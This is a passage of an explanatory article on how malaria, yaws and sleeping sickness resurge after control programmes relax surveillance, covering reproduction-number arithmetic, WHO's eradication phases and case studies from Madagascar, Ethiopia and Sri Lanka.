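# Resurgence of diseases after control programmes relax surveillance

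## What disease control does, and what counts as a resurgence

A disease resurgence is a sustained rise in a disease after control measures had suppressed it. Health services can greatly reduce an infection by spraying insecticide, treating whole villages or searching for patients. If they then cut back this work, a few remaining cases can start the infection spreading again. Most documented examples involve malaria, a parasitic disease that mosquitoes carry from person to person, but yaws and African sleeping sickness also resurged in the twentieth century. Control of all three depends heavily on surveillance, the continuing work of finding, confirming, reporting and following up cases, because without it nobody can tell whether a disease has gone or has only become hard to detect.

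### Control, elimination and eradication

The usual definitions of control, elimination and eradication come from a 1997 workshop, which Dowdle summarised in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. Control means keeping a disease at a locally acceptable level, which requires continued effort. Dowdle's example is diarrhoeal disease, which clean water and treatment reduce but do not end. Elimination means reducing new infections to zero in a defined area. Most countries have eliminated poliomyelitis, but they still vaccinate because a traveller can bring the virus back. Eradication means permanently reducing infections to zero worldwide. Smallpox is the standard example, and countries could stop vaccinating against it once it was gone.

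Only eradication makes it safe to stop control measures altogether, but people easily forget this because they use the terms loosely. The Carter Center, an American health charity, also lists diseases "no longer considered a public health problem", such as leprosy below one case per 10,000 people. This is a level of control, and it leaves plenty of infection. Officials in the 1950s and 1960s also spoke of "eradicating" malaria from a single country. Hay, Smith and Snow (2008), in *Measuring malaria endemicity from intense to interrupted transmission*, call that a non-sequitur, since a single country can achieve only elimination.

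### How many infections each case causes

Whether a disease grows or shrinks depends on the average number of new infections each existing one produces. The basic reproduction number, R0, is this average in a population where everybody is susceptible and there are no control measures. The controlled reproduction number, Rc, is the same average with control measures in place. The World Health Organization's malaria glossary (WHO, 2025) uses "adjusted" instead of "controlled". When Rc is below 1, the disease declines.

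Suppose R0 is 5 and control measures prevent 84% of onward infections. Rc is then 0.8, so 100 cases lead to 80, those lead to 64, and after ten rounds of infection about 11 are left. R0 is still 5, so if the measures stop at that point, the 11 infect about 55 people, who infect about 275. How quickly this happens depends on the time between rounds.

Indoor residual spraying shows how a measure lowers Rc. It coats the inside walls of houses, where many malaria mosquitoes rest after biting, with a long-lasting insecticide. The parasite typically needs more than a week inside the mosquito before the insect can pass it on, so a mosquito that dies before then never infects anyone. Mendis, Rietveld and colleagues explain in *From malaria control to eradication* that transmission is much more sensitive to how long mosquitoes live than to how many there are. But the effect lasts only as long as the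 insecticide does. As Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) argue in *Malaria resurgence*, R0 depends on local ecology, the mosquito species and living conditions, and ordinary control work usually doesn't change it. Economic development can lower R0 over decades, sometimes far enough that a country no longer needs active measures.

### Surveillance as a chain

A person falls ill and goes to a clinic. A health worker takes blood, and a microscopist finds the parasite. The clinic reports the case, and staff then visit the patient to work out where they caught the infection, and return later to check that the treatment worked. Finally, staff test and treat the people living nearby. If any step fails, the programme loses track of the case and of anyone that person goes on to infect. These losses compound, so if 80% of infections get through each of five steps, only about a third get through all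 five.

Passive case detection relies on patients choosing to come to a clinic. Active case detection sends staff out to test people where they live or work, either around a known case or among groups at high risk. Passive detection is much cheaper, but it misses people who don't seek treatment. India's Chadha Committee, which the government appointed in 1963 to plan what should follow the country's malaria campaign, found that villagers living more than about two miles from a health centre generally sought treatment only for conditions that were painful or kept them off work. Even then, many sent a friend or relative in their place, so staff could not take the patient's blood. The committee wanted health workers to visit homes, with one basic unit for every 5,000 people, but settled for one per 10,000 because money and staff were short.

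Passive detection also misses people who carry the malaria parasite without feeling ill. This matters less while malaria is common, because sick patients alone keep clinics busy, but it matters a great deal when cases are near zero, so the definition of a case changes. In countries still controlling malaria, WHO counts a confirmed infection with illness as a case. In countries that are eliminating malaria or have eliminated it, any confirmed infection counts, even without symptoms.

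### The four phases of the malaria eradication plan

In 1955 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, launched the Global Malaria Eradication Programme. It relied mainly on DDT, an insecticide that needed only one or two applications a year. Mosquitoes in Greece had shown resistance to DDT by 1951, so the planners were in a hurry. Greek experience also seemed to show that if a country interrupted transmission completely for a few years, it could stop spraying without malaria coming back. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) describes this as the first principle of the global plan. WHO's expert committee on malaria wrote the principle into its definition of eradication as a time-limited campaign "carried out to such a degree of perfection" that transmission would not resume when it ended. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global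 Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) quotes this definition and contrasts it with control, which the committee regarded as work of indefinite duration.

The plan had four phases.

| Phase | Main work | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory | Surveys, mapping, recruiting and training staff | Organisation ready to spray every house |
| Attack | Spraying all houses in the malarious area | Fewer than 0.5 infections per 1,000 people a year, with 5 to 10% of people tested and no infected infants |
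| Consolidation | General spraying stops; staff search for and treat every remaining case | Three years without a locally acquired case |
| Maintenance | Ordinary health services watch for imported cases | None, until malaria has gone worldwide |

The attack phase was supposed to take three to four years. Hay and colleagues divide this into 1 to 1.5 years to interrupt transmission, then a wait for existing infections to die out. That wait was 1 to 1.5 years for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, and 2 to 2.5 years for *Plasmodium vivax*, which can lie dormant in the liver and cause a relapse months later. WHO expected the first three phases together to last five to eight years, according to *A ‘Textbook Pattern’?*, a history of malaria control in Jamaica.

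The condition about infants is a test for recent transmission. An adult with parasites in the blood may have caught them years ago, but a baby born after spraying began must have caught them recently, so even one infected baby means transmission is probably still going on.

The other two numbers have to be read together. The annual parasite incidence is the number of confirmed infections per 1,000 people in a year, and the annual blood examination rate is the share of the population tested. If staff in a district of 100,000 people test 10,000 and find 50 infections, the incidence is 0.5 per 1,000, exactly at the threshold. If they test only 2,000 and find 20, the incidence is 0.2 per 1,000 and the district passes easily, even though infection is twice as common among the people tested. A low incidence means very little unless enough people are tested, so the plan set a minimum examination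 rate. Karunaweera and colleagues give this minimum as 5 to 10%, while both Nájera and colleagues and Hay and colleagues give 10%.

The thresholds were less scientific than they look. In the mid-1950s, Nájera and colleagues write, nobody had a clear idea of how to organise a surveillance system that could detect the last cases. The expert committee first suggested only that the search should intensify as cases fell to "manageable proportions". Campaign managers found this too vague and asked for figures. The committee supplied them, while insisting that local experience and capacity should still guide the decision, and managers promptly treated the figures as gates to pass through. In 1964 the committee cut the incidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 per 1,000. Hay and colleagues give the reason: national programmes had often overestimated how complete their surveillance was, and outbreaks were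 common after they stopped spraying at the higher level. (Sri Lanka had already stopped, in 1963.)

Consolidation is the risky step, because it replaces spraying with surveillance. During the attack phase, insecticide on bedroom walls kills mosquitoes whether or not anyone knows that the people they have bitten are infected, so a programme with poor case finding can still hold Rc below 1. Once spraying stops, that protection wears off. Control then depends on how quickly staff find and treat each new case before more mosquitoes pick up the parasite, and an infection they miss can spread at close to R0. Mendis and colleagues describe the same change in modern programmes, which have to move from covering the whole population with preventive measures to detecting and investigating every case.

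By 1963, according to the Chadha Committee, areas of India with about 250 million inhabitants had entered consolidation. The committee warned that no area should disband its malaria staff until the general health services could take over surveillance. It evidently doubted that those services were ready, since its report is largely a list of the workers, microscopes and bicycles they still lacked.

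To enter the maintenance phase, an area had to go three years without local transmission, and staff had to be able to trace every case to an infection from abroad, a relapse of an old infection, a blood transfusion, or direct spread from an imported case. This again depends on good surveillance, since an area that tests nobody will also record three years without a case. WHO no longer uses the names of the four phases, but it still requires at least three consecutive years without local transmission, and a working national surveillance system, before it certifies a country as malaria-free.

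### Resurgence and rebound

Cohen and colleagues, who wanted to collect every documented malaria resurgence, defined one as a rising trend in malaria after control efforts had suppressed it. The rise had to last longer than a single year or transmission season and occur where control measures had previously reduced endemic malaria. They therefore excluded a cluster of 22 cases in Trinidad in 1994–95 and an outbreak in Jamaica 44 years after elimination, because neither looked like a sustained trend. They also excluded an increase in the highlands of north-eastern Tanzania, for lack of evidence that control efforts had previously suppressed malaria there.

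The definition sets no minimum size and does not require that the disease had ever reached zero. A slight upward drift and a national epidemic both qualify, though Cohen and colleagues concede that the two may have very different practical importance. WHO has a separate term, "re-establishment of transmission", for places that had interrupted transmission. Its minimum sign is three or more local cases of the same parasite species a year, in the same spot, for three years running, so waiting for it would mean reacting very late.

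José Nájera, a former WHO malariologist, described a resurgence as "the return to a state of equilibrium which has been disturbed". The equilibrium is the level of disease at which enough people are infected or partly immune that each case leads to one new case on average. Control measures push the disease below that level and hold it there. On this view, withdrawing the measures is enough to cause a resurgence, as long as some infection remains or arrives from elsewhere. A hardier parasite or a more dangerous mosquito can make the resurgence worse, but neither is necessary.

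Rebound is a rise in disease above its old level because people lost their immunity while the disease was rare. Adults who have had malaria many times usually have some protection against severe illness, which fades without repeated infection. Cohen and colleagues treat rebound as a hypothetical possibility and distinguish it from resurgence, which is a return towards the old level. WHO's glossary uses "rebound" more narrowly, for the extra malaria that people may suffer after a temporary protection, such as a course of preventive drugs, runs out, compared with people of the same age who never had it.

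### The three diseases

*Plasmodium* parasites cause malaria, and female *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry them from one person's blood to another's. The disease mostly affects poor people in the tropics and subtropics, and most of those who die are young African children.

Yaws is a bacterial infection of the skin and bones that spreads through skin contact with an infected person's sores. The bacterium is closely related to the one that causes syphilis. Most patients are children under 15 in poor, humid, rural parts of the tropics.

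African sleeping sickness is caused by trypanosomes, single-celled parasites that tsetse flies transmit when they bite. The parasites eventually invade the brain, and the disease usually kills untreated patients. It affects rural people in sub-Saharan Africa who farm, fish, hunt or herd animals where the flies live. In the most common form, people may carry the parasite for months or years before they feel seriously ill.

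## How fast a suppressed infection grows back

Early in a resurgence, the number of infections multiplies by about the same factor in each round of transmission. In the earlier example, 11 remaining cases became 55 and then 275 once control measures stopped. The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how soon a country will face an epidemic after relaxing control. That time depends much more on how quickly infections multiply than on how few the campaign left.

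### The growth formula

Suppose a place has N0 infections and each one causes Rc others. One round later there are N0 × Rc infections, two rounds later N0 × Rc², and after k rounds N0 × Rc^k. The generation time, T, is the average interval between one infection and the infections it causes. A period of t days contains t/T rounds, so after t days the number is

N(t) = N0 × Rc^(t/T)

Epidemiologists usually write this as an exponential:

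N(t) = N0 × e^(rt), where r = ln(Rc) / T

If infections grow exponentially at a rate of r per day, they take ln(N/N0) / r days to rise from N0 to N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The doubling time is ln(2) / r, or about 0.69 / r days.

If Rc = 2 and the generation time is 60 days, infections grow at a rate of 0.69 / 60, or about 0.0116 per day, and double every 60 days. Going from 20 infections to 20,000 takes just under ten doublings, or about 600 days. A 60-day generation time is plausible for malaria. Tulu (1996), in *Determinants of malaria transmission in the highlands of Ethiopia*, allows about 10 days for the parasite to make a person ill and 11 to 20 days for it to develop inside the mosquito. An untreated person can go on infecting mosquitoes for months.

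The formula for r is approximate because it treats every interval as exactly 60 days, while some people infect others within a month and some after half a year. The quick transmissions start new chains sooner, so infections grow faster than they would if every interval were 60 days. If the intervals follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few very long ones), r becomes (Rc − 1) / T, and infections in the example double every 42 days.

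### Fewer cases or slower growth

If the campaign had left 2 infections instead of 20, reaching 20,000 would take about 800 days, only 200 days longer. The delay grows with the logarithm of the reduction, so another tenfold reduction, if it were possible, would add only another 200 days.

Lowering Rc has a much bigger effect, because r is in the denominator. The table keeps the 60-day generation time and varies only Rc.

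| Rc after control is relaxed | Doubling time | From 20 to 20,000 infections | Extra time if only 2 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 days | 260 days | 86 days |
| 2 | 60 days | 600 days | 200 days |
| 1.5 | 103 days | 2.8 years | 11 months |
| 1.2 | 228 days | 6.2 years | 2.1 years |

A programme that keeps enough measures in place to hold Rc at 1.2 delays resurgence far longer than one that drives cases a little lower and then stops all measures.

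N0 also has to include undetected infections. *Dramatic resurgence of malaria after 7 years of intensive vector control interventions* (2024) reports repeated tests of the same residents in Tororo, a district of eastern Uganda. Between April and September 2021, microscopy found parasites in 5% of them, but more sensitive tests raised this to 17%. In the example with Rc = 2, a programme whose true starting number is three times its estimate has about 95 fewer days than that estimate implies. Yaws also has a hidden population, made up of people with latent infections.

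### Imported cases, chance and seasons

A country with no local infections would seem to have N0 = 0, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. But travellers keep arriving. If they bring in m infections a day, the number of infections changes at the rate

dN/dt = rN + m

The first term is growth from existing infections and the second is arrivals. The solution is N(t) = (N0 + m/r) × e^(rt) − m/r. Steady imports therefore have almost the same effect as starting with m/r extra infections. With one imported infection a month and the same growth rate as before, m/r is about 2.9. A country with no local infections and one import a month therefore reaches 20,000 infections after about 765 days, slightly sooner than a country that starts with 2 local infections and closed borders.

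A suppressed infection grows back only if Rc is above 1. If Rc is 0.8, each imported infection starts a chain that averages five cases, including the first, and then dies out. Many countries that eliminated malaria have stayed free of it for decades despite imported cases, so presumably their Rc was below or close to 1, or their health services responded quickly.

The formula also treats infections as a smooth quantity, which is misleading when there are only two of them. An infected person may recover before a mosquito bites them, or the mosquito may die too soon. In a simple model where each infection transmits at a steady rate and ends at a random moment, the chance that a single case's chain dies out is 1/Rc. For Rc = 2, that chance is a half for one case, a quarter for two cases and about one in a million for 20. The logarithmic rule therefore understates the value of the last stage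 of a campaign. Reducing infections from 20 to 2 delays resurgence by 200 days and also gives a one-in-four chance that the infection disappears without further help. Imported cases remove most of that benefit, because each one can start a new chain. With one imported case a month, the probability that none takes hold in a year is one in 4,096.

Regrowth also depends on the season, since Rc can be well above 1 in the rains and well below it in the dry months. Suppose Rc is 2 for half the year and 0.5 for the other half. Three rounds of doubling and three of halving leave the number of infections unchanged over the year. If the favourable season lasts one round longer and the dry season one round shorter, infections grow fourfold every year. Malaria was strongly seasonal in the highlands around Debre Zeit, south-east of Addis Ababa, where October to December accounted for 58% of malaria admissions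 at the local hospital from 1981 to 1992. Tulu found that transmission there continued more or less all year round in 1988, 1991 and 1992, when cases were also unusually high.

### What a late alarm costs

If a programme notices a resurgence D days late, it faces e^(rD) times as many infections, where r is the exponential growth rate per day. With a doubling time of 60 days, a two-month delay doubles the outbreak, a six-month delay multiplies it by eight, and a year's delay multiplies it by almost seventy. A country that checks its malaria figures once a year can easily be that late.

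Even with faster reporting, a resurgence is hard to detect early because small case counts vary by chance. In a district with 20 cases per round, the next round should bring 18 if Rc is 0.9 and 22 if it is 1.1, but chance alone easily shifts a count of this size by four or five, so one round isn't enough to tell whether the disease is dying out or returning. After six rounds, about a year, the expected numbers are 11 and 35, and the difference is obvious. Seasons add to the delay, because the fairest comparison is with the same month of the previous year.

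### Where the growth stops

Exponential growth ends as mosquitoes increasingly bite people who already have the parasite. In the simplest model, people can catch the infection again as soon as they recover. When a share I of the population is infected, each case causes R0 × (1 − I) new ones. Growth stops when this product is 1, at I = 1 − 1/R0. The infection settles at 50% of the population if R0 is 2 and at 80% if R0 is 5. Real malaria is more complicated, since some people get far more bites than others and adults build up resistance. But in this model the final level doesn't depend on how many infections remain when control stops, so a very successful campaign and a mediocre one lead to the same level of infection if both stop completely.

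The Garki project in northern Nigeria came close to testing how fast suppressed malaria grows back. From 1969 to 1976 it tried to interrupt transmission in the West African savanna, where malaria is intense. WHO's account of the research is Molineaux and Gramiccia's *The Garki Project* (1980). Teams sprayed houses with the insecticide propoxur in seven rounds. In some villages they also used mass drug administration, giving the whole community sulfalene-pyrimethamine either 9 or 23 times over two years. According to *Setting the scene and generating evidence for malaria elimination in Southern Mozambique*, this greatly reduced malaria but didn't eliminate it. Cohen and colleagues report that the share of people with parasites fell below 5% and returned to about 50% after the work ended, and they date the resurgence to 1974–75. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so the doubling time must have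 been a matter of months.

Blood samples from Garki independently support this. Antibodies are evidence of past exposure to the parasite, and in young children that exposure is recent because they have not lived long. During the intervention, children in treated villages acquired antibodies more slowly than children elsewhere. *Measuring changes in transmission of neglected tropical diseases, malaria, and enteric pathogens* shows that transmission recovered afterwards and that the antibody pattern closely matched the parasite counts.

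The evidence from Pare-Taveta, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, is less consistent. A pilot project there greatly reduced malaria between 1956 and 1959, and Cohen and colleagues report that it was back to its earlier level within three years of the project's end. That can't be true of the whole area. Matola and Magayuka (1981), in *Malaria in the Pare area of Tanzania*, surveyed South Pare 20 years after spraying stopped and found significantly fewer people with malaria than before the project, although for ten years the mosquitoes had been as numerous and as often infected as they were before it. They thought the main reason was that people were taking antimalarial drugs, which would have kept Rc below R0 and let the infection settle at a lower level. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* (2022) makes the more general point that illness and death need not return in full if mosquito control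 or access to treatment improved during the campaign and the improvement lasts.

### When people have lost their immunity

An infection can also return at a higher level than before. Suppose R0 is 2 and that, unlike in the model above, infection gives lasting immunity. In the long run, about half the population is immune at any time and each case leads to one more. If a campaign suppresses the infection for a generation, almost nobody is immune when it returns. The number of infected people then peaks when half the population has had the disease, but they keep passing it on until about 80% have had it. In an ordinary year before the campaign, only newcomers such as young children would have caught it.

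Malaria immunity doesn't last and mainly protects against severe illness, so an overshoot is more likely to appear in deaths than in the share of people carrying parasites. The ages of those who die also change, and *Malaria in the African highlands* (1998) describes outbreaks that kill adults as well as children in populations with little immunity.

*La reconquête des Hautes Terres de Madagascar par le paludisme* (Mouchet, Laventure and colleagues, 1997) describes the best-documented example, malaria in the central highlands of Madagascar. From 1949 a campaign of DDT spraying and chloroquine, an antimalarial drug, cut the share of people with parasites from 25–30% near the capital to 0.16%. Officials considered malaria eradicated in 1961 and stopped spraying, except in three areas where the mosquito *Anopheles funestus*, the main carrier, had survived. Spraying there ended around 1975. Red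 Cross volunteers kept giving children free chloroquine at local centres until the government withdrew its support in 1979. By then the mosquito had reappeared around the capital.

The rise from 0.16% to 30% took until the late 1980s, although it required fewer than eight doublings. Mouchet and colleagues think the chloroquine centres and early treatment had held the parasite back. Cases then roughly doubled each year from 1985 to 1987. A Catholic clinic at Analaroa, which confirmed its diagnoses by microscope, recorded 575 cases in 1985, 2,052 in 1987 and 2,158 in 1988, when growth had almost stopped. Numbers stayed high until 1993, then fell to 267 in 1994 after spraying resumed across the highlands in December 1993. Surveys in 1992 found parasites in 30–35% of people, which was not significantly different from 1948. Mouchet and colleagues conclude that malaria had returned to the level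 the highlands could support, so the word "epidemic" is slightly misleading.

The government had been reporting an increase since 1981, but the reports attracted little attention. Localised DDT spraying and wide distribution of chloroquine began in 1988. Over a seven-year delay, infections would multiply 128-fold if they doubled every year, or about elevenfold if they doubled every two years.

Nobody knows how many people died. Published figures for the whole highlands differ by a factor of thirty:

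- A WHO consultant, A. Noguer, estimated 70,000 to 100,000 deaths a year in 1988, and a second expert agreed.
- Mouchet and a colleague, later the same year, estimated 10,000 to 25,000 a year, close to the health ministry's own figure.
- The newspaper *Le Monde* reported 300,000 a year in 1989, relying on a nurse who had visited the area for a charity.
- *Determining areas that require indoor insecticide spraying using Multi Criteria Evaluation* gives about 30,000 for the whole epidemic.

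Deaths in Manarintsoa, a village near the capital, allow a rough check on the estimates. The annual death rate there rose from 14 per 1,000 people in 1985 to 53 in 1987. About 2.5 million people lived in the area at risk, judging by the number later protected by spraying. The same increase across that population would have meant nearly 100,000 extra deaths a year, the top of Noguer's range. But researchers went to Manarintsoa because so many people were dying there. They found parasites in 74% of its inhabitants, against 5 to 45% in surveys around Ivato, also near the capital. The highest estimates can therefore be right only if the whole region was as badly off as one of its worst villages, or worse. Mouchet, Sircoulon and colleagues, in *La recrudescence du paludisme dans les Hautes-Terres d'Afrique et de Madagascar*, call figures of 100,000 to 300,000 deaths exaggerated. Mouchet was defending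 his own estimate, but the lower range looks more believable.

It is also hard to say how much of Madagascar's death toll was due to lost immunity. Almost twenty years without transmission had removed whatever protection people had, but Mouchet and colleagues doubt it was ever very strong. Chloroquine was also scarce and expensive, and patients died who could have survived with treatment. Without death rates from before 1949, nobody can tell whether Madagascar suffered a true rebound.

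### A measured doubling time

The clearest long record of regrowth comes from Debre Zeit, where Tulu studied 430 localities with about 400,000 inhabitants. Reported malaria rose sixtyfold, from 1.1 cases per 1,000 person-years in 1980 to 65.9 in 1989. (A person-year is one person observed for one year.) The average exponential growth rate was therefore ln(65.9 / 1.1) / 9, or 0.45 per year, which gives a doubling time of 0.69 / 0.45, or about 1.5 years.

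With a generation time of 60 days, this rate corresponds to an Rc of only 1.08, averaged over the seasons. Madagascar's yearly doubling corresponds to about 1.12. Slightly more than one new infection per existing one, sustained over time, was enough to cause these resurgences. Cases have grown much faster elsewhere. Sri Lanka's cases doubled about every five months in the 1960s. In the Upper East Region of Ghana, the authorities suspended spraying in 2015, and there were about five times as many confirmed cases between May and October as a year earlier, according to *An observational analysis of the impact of indoor residual spraying*.

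Malaria grew back at Debre Zeit for several reasons, so the 1.5 years doesn't measure the effect of stopping spraying alone. Cohen and colleagues report that American and WHO funding ended after a military takeover in 1974, and that the number of houses treated with DDT fell from 117,040 in 1974 to 8,139 in 1985. Chloroquine was also failing. When Tulu followed 29 patients in the early 1990s, 25 still had parasites a week after treatment began. The highlands were getting warmer too. Warmth speeds up the parasite's development in the mosquito, which raises Rc and shortens the generation time.

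Tulu regards warming as the main cause. Each additional degree in the average night-time temperature was associated with up to 64% more falciparum malaria two months later. *Malaria trends in Ethiopian highlands track the 2000 'slowdown' in global warming* (2021), a later analysis of the same district, also links its malaria to temperature. However, Tulu's statistical method treats each month as independent of the last, which, as Tulu acknowledges, makes the associations look stronger than they are. Tulu also makes a good case that DDT was important. In 1973 both days and nights were abnormally warm, yet malaria hardly rose; teams were still spraying almost everywhere. Cases began to climb around 1980, after spraying had declined but well before the marked warming of 1988. A reasonable reading is that weaker control let the infection grow, and warmth and drug resistance then made it grow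 faster. In Madagascar, by contrast, temperatures were stable, and 1984–88 was slightly cooler than the years before.

### Real growth and extra testing

All of these growth rates except those from population surveys are calculated from reported cases. If clinics always find one infection in ten, the missed infections don't affect r, because the fraction found cancels out in the calculation. But if clinics go from finding one in ten to one in five, reported cases double even if there is no more malaria than before.

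Ethiopia's national figures show how large this effect might be. In 1980–81 the malaria service examined 555,786 blood slides and found 73,065 infections, or 13.1%. In 1987–88 it examined 967,544 and found 408,760, or 42.2%. Reported cases rose 5.6-fold because the service did 1.7 times as many tests and the share that were positive was 3.2 times as high. Counting all the reported growth gives a doubling time of 2.8 years, while counting only the rise in the positive share gives 4.2 years. The true doubling time may fall outside this range. Sick people go to clinics, so more illness can itself lead to more testing, and the positive share can rise simply because staff become more selective about whom they test.

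Changes elsewhere in a health system can also raise the number of cases a clinic records. Malaria cases at the Analaroa clinic tripled in 1980, the year after the government stopped supplying the chloroquine centres. Mouchet and colleagues point out that this may have been a real surge, or the clinic may have been seeing patients who had nowhere else to go. The later increase is better evidence of a real surge, because malaria's share of the clinic's patients also rose, from under 10% in 1985 to over 20% in 1987 and 1988.

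Errors in individual figures have a fairly small effect on estimated growth rates. Tulu gives 65.9 per 1,000 for Debre Zeit in an initial review, but the final series in the thesis peaks at 25.6, in 1988. Using the lower peak with the same starting point lengthens the doubling time only from 1.5 to 1.8 years.

Testing a fixed sample of people, sick or well, avoids most of these problems, because an increase can't be the result of more patients coming to clinics. *Changing Patterns of Malaria Epidemiology between 2002 and 2010 in Western Kenya* (Zhou, Afrane and colleagues, 2011) reports that in Kombewa, an average of 8.9% of people had parasites in late 2006, 30% in 2007 and nearly 50% at one point in 2008, about the level before the decline. In Tororo, the share rose from 5% to 29% between mid-2021 and mid-2022, after the programme had switched to a different insecticide, and fell when it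 switched back.

Debre Zeit had surveys of this kind from 1974. Each year during the peak season, staff took blood from everyone in one out of seven households. Overall, they found parasites in about 2% of people, compared with 35% of clinic patients. The surveys stopped in 1987, a year before the reported peak, so the only records for the worst years are of people who sought treatment or lived where someone had reported an outbreak.

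## Malaria in Sri Lanka: from 17 cases to half a million in six years

In 1963 Ceylon, which became Sri Lanka in 1972, recorded 17 cases of malaria. In 1969 it recorded about 538,000. Between those years, the government stopped spraying houses with DDT, which explains much of the rise. It doesn't explain where the parasite had survived, or why about four years passed before cases rose sharply.

### From the epidemic of 1934–35 to DDT

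Sri Lanka's main malaria mosquito, *Anopheles culicifacies*, breeds in clean, still water, so a drought can be more dangerous than heavy rain. In the dry zone, which covers the north, east and south-east, pools formed every rainy season and malaria was always present. In the wet south-west, constant rain usually flushed out the rivers, so few mosquitoes could breed. People there seldom caught malaria and had little immunity to it. When a monsoon failed, the rivers shrank into pools and the mosquito spread into the region.

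This happened in 1934. About 80,000 people died within seven months, as Cousins (2017) reports in *Sri Lankans vigilant after bidding farewell to malaria*. Estimates of the number infected differ widely:

- WHO's *Sri Lanka free of malaria* (2017), a case study of the whole campaign, gives 1.5 million people.
- Zubair, Galappaththy and colleagues, in *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño*, give three million cases, or 60% of the population.
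- Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka*, give 5.5 million cases, which would be more than one attack for every inhabitant.

Migration probably helped the epidemic spread. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* (Wijesundere and Ramasamy, 2017) describes plantation workers who lost their jobs in the Depression and looked for work in the dry zone. They soon caught malaria and went home ill, to districts where the drought had just increased the number of mosquitoes. Gem miners did much the same in 1967.

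DDT spraying began in November 1945 around Kekirawa, in Anuradhapura district, and reached other parts of the country by 1947. Sri Lanka suited the method unusually well because it had only one important species of malaria mosquito, which usually rested inside houses after biting, and the sea made it hard for new mosquitoes to arrive. Reported malaria cases fell from about 2.8 million in 1946 (413 per 1,000 people) to 91,990 in 1953 (11 per 1,000).

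In 1954 and 1955 the government cut back spraying in many regions. Cases were falling, and mosquitoes in other countries had reportedly become resistant to DDT (Wisden, Hewadikaram and colleagues, 2024, *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases*). When malaria began to rise, the campaign could see it because "vigilance units" were still looking for cases, and it quickly resumed spraying. By 1958 the annual total was down to 1,037 cases. In 1963 an official could reasonably have concluded from this episode that a cutback was easy to reverse.

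### Seventeen cases

Sri Lanka joined the global eradication programme in 1958. It skipped the preparatory phase of WHO's four-phase plan because malaria levels were already fairly low and the country had the necessary staff and facilities. The dry zone started in the attack phase, with full spraying. The wet and intermediate zones, where nobody had found signs of transmission, started in the consolidation phase, without spraying.

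The programme was well equipped to find cases. The post could deliver a blood slide from anywhere on the island to the central laboratory within 24 hours. From April 1961 the law required doctors to report malaria. The annual blood examination rate soon exceeded WHO's recommended 5–10%. In May 1960 staff tested a fifth of the island's infants and found no parasites in any of them, which suggested that transmission had recently stopped.

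Of the 17 people with malaria in 1963, 11 had caught it abroad and six locally. *Malaria* (Abeyaratne, 1999), a lecture by a paediatrician who saw the later epidemic, gives an annual incidence below 0.005 per 1,000 people. That was less than a hundredth of the 0.5 limit WHO had set for ending general spraying, and less than a twentieth of the stricter limit it adopted in 1964.

Accounts differ on when spraying stopped. Karunaweera and colleagues say that the campaign halted it in April 1963, except for "barrier" spraying around jungle areas, but sprayed some places again within months because new cases had appeared. Abeyaratne and Wisden and colleagues put the end of spraying in 1964, and Wijesundere and Ramasamy date the consolidation phase to the same year. These are probably different steps in one gradual withdrawal, but if spraying did end in April 1963, that year's count of 17 cases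 covers eight months of reduced protection.

Wijesundere and Ramasamy call the withdrawal a disastrous mistake by complacent officials. That seems slightly unfair, because Sri Lanka easily met WHO's conditions for stopping, and Abeyaratne recalls that the government acted on WHO's advice. WHO's 2017 case study lists "premature cessation" of spraying among the causes of the resurgence, although it wasn't premature under WHO's own rules in 1963.

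Sri Lanka did not do enough of the surveillance that was supposed to replace spraying. The WHO case study twice lists insufficient surveillance as a cause, once for the whole country and once for the scattered jungle areas where malaria had survived.

### Where the parasite survived

A national blood examination rate is an average, so a country of ten million people can test a million of them every year without testing anybody in a particular forest hamlet. People in remote settlements were the hardest to test and also the most likely to have malaria, because spray teams had trouble reaching them too. The infant survey had a similar weakness, since it covered a fifth of infants and staff would have found it much easier to visit those near a road. There were therefore probably more local cases in 1963 than the six recorded, though nobody knows how many.

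The barrier spraying around jungle areas shows that the campaign knew roughly where the danger was. But spraying houses at the edge of a forest could not stop infected people from leaving the forest and carrying malaria home.

Illegal gem miners were digging in the Laggala-Pallegama area of central Sri Lanka. Abeyaratne recalls that they left their pits open, and that the pits filled with stagnant water and bred mosquitoes. Very remote villages nearby still had the parasite. The miners caught it, fled to their home villages and carried it to districts where mosquitoes were breeding actively again. The headline of a Science News article, *Malaria Returns to Ceylon Amid Gem Strike*, supports the outline of this account. It appeared in February 1968, early in the explosive phase.

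Wisden and colleagues give a slightly different sequence. After spraying ended, small clusters of *Plasmodium falciparum* and *Plasmodium malariae* infection reappeared and multiplied over the next three years. *Plasmodium vivax* then caused most of the 800 cases the campaign recorded between July and September 1967. Most patients lived in development projects and new farming settlements in the dry and intermediate zones. The infection reached the gem-mining centre at Elahera and the pilgrimage town of Kataragama, and visitors spread it from there. The two accounts fit together reasonably well, since in both the parasite spread from thinly populated country through places where people from all over the island gathered and then dispersed.

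By then a large part of the population was susceptible. DDT had protected most of the island for about 20 years, so many people under 20 had probably never had malaria. Resettlement schemes added families from districts where the disease had always been rare. Zubair and colleagues report that settlers without immunity, forest clearing and abandoned gem pits were all present in late 1967 and 1968.

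### Drought and the late alarm

Low rainfall in the wet zone, which Abeyasinghe and colleagues mention, also made conditions worse, because drying rivers there leave pools where mosquitoes breed. But drought alone can't have been enough. Before DDT, Sri Lanka had an epidemic every three to five years, usually when rainfall was low and temperatures were high. The campaign's list of epidemic years, which Zubair and colleagues reproduce, has none between 1945–46 and 1967. The island is unlikely to have gone two decades without a bad dry spell, so spraying had presumably stopped droughts from causing epidemics. Low rainfall may explain why cases surged in 1967 and not in 1965, but the same drought in 1960 would probably have had very little effect.

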